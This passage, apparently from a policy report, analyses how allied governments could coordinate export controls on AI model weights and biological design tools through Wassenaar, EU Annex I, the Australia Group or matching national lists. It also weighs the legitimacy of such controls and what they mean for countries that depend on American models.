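Under this condition, EU governments could use the method for AI only if they had a link to a regime, most obviously a proposal they had supported in Wassenaar or the Australia Group. Without such a link, the EU would need ordinary legislation or separate national lists. A government that expected Russia to veto an AI entry would still have a reason to propose it, because the technical discussion could produce a text for others to adopt.

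### Chips, quantum computers and no AI models

Published accounts of the 2025 and 2026 additions mention no AI models or model weights. The closest entries cover the hardware that AI developers use. The 2025 list includes chips with a total processing performance of at least 6,000. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800 on the same scale.

The 2026 list adds some slower chips designed for data centres. According to the National Law Review, these need a licence if they score at least 1,600 and their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the relevant area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip that scores 3,000 needs a licence if that area is 500 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6, but not if it is 600, which gives a density of 5.

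The software entries in the 2026 list are for the new chipmaking equipment. AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide for exporters, names electronic components, chipmaking tools, special materials and turbine technology among the additions, along with certain "libraries". These are technical databases that let equipment trigger roadside bombs early or stop them from exploding. The libraries entry is a useful precedent for AI because it controls data according to what the data enables a machine to do, and drafters could describe model weights in a similar way.

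Adding AI models to Annex I, the EU's dual-use control list, would have two side effects. EU sanctions ban the sale of Annex I items to Russia, with some exceptions, so the ban would automatically cover listed models. The EU's general software note would also apply unless drafters overrode it. The note exempts public-domain software and programs that anyone can buy online from stock and install without much help from the supplier. A biological design tool sold that way could escape control even if its weights were never published.

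### Which governments would have to act

The United States has most of the leading developers outside China, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest cloud companies. France has Mistral, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Most other likely partners are mainly customers or places where American companies run data centres. A matching control on AI would ask different things of each:

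| Government | For a control on model weights | For a control on biological design tools |
|---|---|---|
| United States | List the weights, with an exception for partners that do the same | List the tools and name a laboratory to test them |
| United Kingdom | Amend its own list | Amend its own list; its AI Security Institute might run the tests |
| France and the rest of the EU | Persuade all 27 governments to accept a commitment, or rely on a French national control | The same, or adopt an Australia Group decision |
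| Japan, Canada, Norway and similar partners | Copy the entry so that weights stored there cannot leave without a licence | Copy the entry and find the universities and companies that build such tools |

A control on model weights could begin with very few governments. Matching rules in the United States, Britain and France would cover nearly all the leading closed models developed outside China, though they would cover very little without the United States. To take part, the American government would have to return to the kind of control it formally rescinded in November 2026.

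A partner's controls matter even if it only hosts data centres. Suppose an American company copies a listed model's weights to servers in Ireland. If Ireland has an equivalent control, the company does not have to apply for an American licence, and Irish officials must approve any later transfer of the weights outside the EU. Without such a control, American re-export rules may still bind the company, but Irish officials have no licence requirement of their own to enforce.

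Controls on remote use of AI models are harder for states to align. The US Commerce Department treated remote use as an export in June 2026, but there appears to be no EU-wide ruling on hosted models. If this continued, a company might need a licence to serve a customer in Kenya from Virginia, but perhaps not from Dublin. Partners would have to agree on what counts as an export as well as on which items to control. The EU's October 2025 sanctions are one relevant precedent. They restrict the provision of AI services to Russian entities, according to Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls*. The restrictions are based on who the customer is, so officials did not have to define a dangerous model.

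Controls on biological design tools need a wider group of states, because universities and small companies in many countries can build these tools. It would also be harder for BIS to judge whether two states' controls are "equivalent". BIS can easily compare two compute thresholds, as it compares the parameters of a quantum computer, but it could not readily compare two laboratory tests of how well a model designs a more dangerous virus. Partners would have to share one test and accept one another's certificates. Otherwise the exception would favour compute thresholds, which are easier to match but are a poor guide to biological risk.

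Even a small group of states should publish a draft of a control before putting it into force. The United States put its 2024 rule into force on the day of publication and took comments for the next 60 days. That was manageable for a few makers of quantum computers, but a control on AI models would affect many more companies. Drafting mistakes can also last a long time, as they did in Wassenaar's entries on hacking software.

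### Expulsion, a new regime or the Australia Group

American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" in January 2024 at their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy. CSIS uses the phrase both for excluding Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement and for continuing without Russia's involvement. Exclusion is almost impossible, since Russia would have to agree to it. National controls and the EU's 500 series achieve much of the second aim without changing Wassenaar.

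The more ambitious alternative is to create a new regime. Some experts want smaller groups, modelled on the G7, that would include important technology suppliers such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. Two Swedish industry associations asked for a separate EU regime. The German engineering association VDMA preferred a simpler approach, with Wassenaar's members carrying out the proposals they had discussed even if Russia vetoed them.

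A new regime for AI could choose its members according to where developers and data centres are. It could also allow decisions by a large majority and require members to tell one another about sales they refuse, which the American exception does not obviously require. But governments would have to negotiate its membership, rules and relationship to Wassenaar before they could list anything. Many national laws refer to Wassenaar's list, so Wassenaar would probably have to continue alongside the new regime.

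Matching controls adopted by smaller groups of states need less agreement than controls adopted through Wassenaar. If each member objects 2% of the time, the rough formula used earlier for consensus gives a proposal a 43% chance of passing among Wassenaar's 42 members and a 58% chance among the EU's 27 governments, which must all accept a commitment. Outside the EU, a country that objects only keeps itself out, and the others can go ahead.

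The Australia Group is better suited than a smaller group of states to controlling biological design tools. It already covers biological weapons, has many more members than the group that adopted matching controls in 2024, and includes neither Russia nor China. The EU is a member and already adds the group's decisions to Annex I. A few governments could agree on a draft entry and then bring it to the Australia Group, much as the United States did with its published draft on synthesizer software. The Australia Group's mandate would not easily extend to general-purpose models whose main danger was cyberattacks or missile design, so matching controls would still be useful for those models.

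### Uneven national lists

National lists leave gaps between countries that trade freely with each other. The European Commission gives the example of a Spanish exporter who cannot send an item to a country outside the EU. The exporter can sell it to a customer in another member state without the same control, and that customer can legally export it to that country. Model weights could be sent by this route in minutes.

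The Commission also found that governments often could not tell which other countries had adopted their controls. Most member states applied another country's list by notifying exporters individually, so no public rule existed. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, complained that separate national listings caused problems.

Moving an item to Annex I solves this within the EU, but only for that item. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) shows that separate lists still existed in July 2026. Catch-all controls also vary. EU law lets member states require a licence when an exporter only suspects that an unlisted item may serve a weapons programme. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) records that 15 countries have done so fully and Belgium partially, while 11 have not. France, Germany and the Netherlands are among the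 11, so an exporter's suspicion about a customer outside the EU may have different legal consequences in France and Italy.

Matching controls can also diverge over time. Britain adopted the EU's extra entries within a week of when they took effect in November 2025. A year later, the EU stopped controlling much of the technology for quantum computers but kept the computers on its list. The 2024 American rule covered both. Unless the United States makes the same change, BIS will have to decide whether the European control is still equivalent. AI definitions would need revising more often, so partners should probably agree to review them together on a fixed date.

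### Legitimacy outside the group

A control adopted by a dozen allies carries less authority than one adopted by a regime. It also strengthens China's complaint that a few suppliers decide what everyone else may buy. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls and that nearly 150 others have weak oversight. Some of the countries with weak oversight copy Wassenaar's list, but they have less reason to copy a smaller group's own list.

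Israeli law adopts Wassenaar's controls automatically, but Shibolet does not report that Israel adopted the extra items the EU and Britain added in 2025. It reports that the Israeli agency in charge of civilian dual-use exports drew exporters' attention to the changes.

Supporters can reply that a matching control binds only exporters in the countries that adopt it, and that each of those governments could have acted alone. The regimes have also survived the practice so far. SIPRI found no significant effort to dismantle the existing instruments in 2025, and the Commission still calls the regimes the best way to agree on controls. The loss of legitimacy is probably tolerable for a narrow list. That loss would grow if allies stopped bringing proposals to the regimes, because countries outside the small group would then have no say even in the technical discussion.

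### Pressure from Washington and suspicion in Beijing

Smaller allies worry that "matching" will mean copying American rules. Under American pressure, the Netherlands stopped the Dutch company ASML from exporting its advanced chipmaking machines to China, as Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual use technologies* recounts. The US National Security Strategy of November 2025 offers better commercial terms, technology sharing and defence contracts to countries that align their export controls with American standards. CSIS warns that the United States may return to controls that apply in other countries if its partners do not adopt equivalent ones.

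A common European list gives individual countries some protection, because neither the United States nor China can attribute it to the Dutch government alone. But all 27 governments must accept each commitment, so China could try to stop a control by threatening trade with one of them. The Commission also wants controls to be based on a European assessment of the risk. For AI, European officials would then have to test American models themselves, or at least see the developers' unpublished results.

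Some sources support the suspicion that the controls aim to contain China. The National Law Review's *BIS Issues Rule Implementation Export Controls Several Advanced Technologies* interprets the 2024 rule as largely an attempt to stop China and other adversaries from advancing in AI. *Export Controls and the Green Agenda in the European Union* says American policy seeks to curb China's growth as well as its military progress. According to CSIS, European governments fear that an openly anti-Chinese coalition would provoke Beijing and endanger trade and investment.

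Governments can point out that the new entries apply worldwide and name no country, but American licensing policy still presumes refusal for China. What a control covers probably matters more than how it is worded. A limit on the most capable general-purpose models would look like an attempt to preserve an American lead. Governments could much more easily defend a limit on models that help make pathogens more dangerous, especially as China has proposed banning exports of techniques for doing so.

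### Guarantees for countries that depend on American models

An ally that adopts an American-style control gives up some freedom to sell its own technology and expects dependable access to American products in return. The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models cast doubt on that expectation, because the licence requirement applied to friendly countries as well as rivals. Norway would lose little by adopting such a control, but France would be restricting Mistral's exports while the United States could still cut off its access to American products.

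A licence exception helps because companies know in advance which countries qualify. But BIS writes the exception and can change it, and can also impose a new requirement on one developer overnight by sending an urgent letter. Allies would need stronger promises before treating the exception as a guarantee.

The 2024 rule has several features they could ask for. It gave exporters 60 days to prepare before the quantum controls applied to most Wassenaar countries. It generally let foreign employees who already worked with the newly controlled technology keep their access, including to later versions. A general licence also let American quantum companies share technology with staff from China and other restricted countries, subject to annual reports and some exclusions. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, took effect immediately and initially covered the company's foreign employees.

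An agreement on AI could require the United States to give notice before withdrawing a model from a partner country, except in emergencies. It could also let hospitals and other essential users keep a model they already rely on while officials investigate a problem. These terms would make it harder for Washington to act quickly. A government worried about biological weapons might accept this for users in countries with equivalent controls, because it could still stop the weights from going elsewhere.
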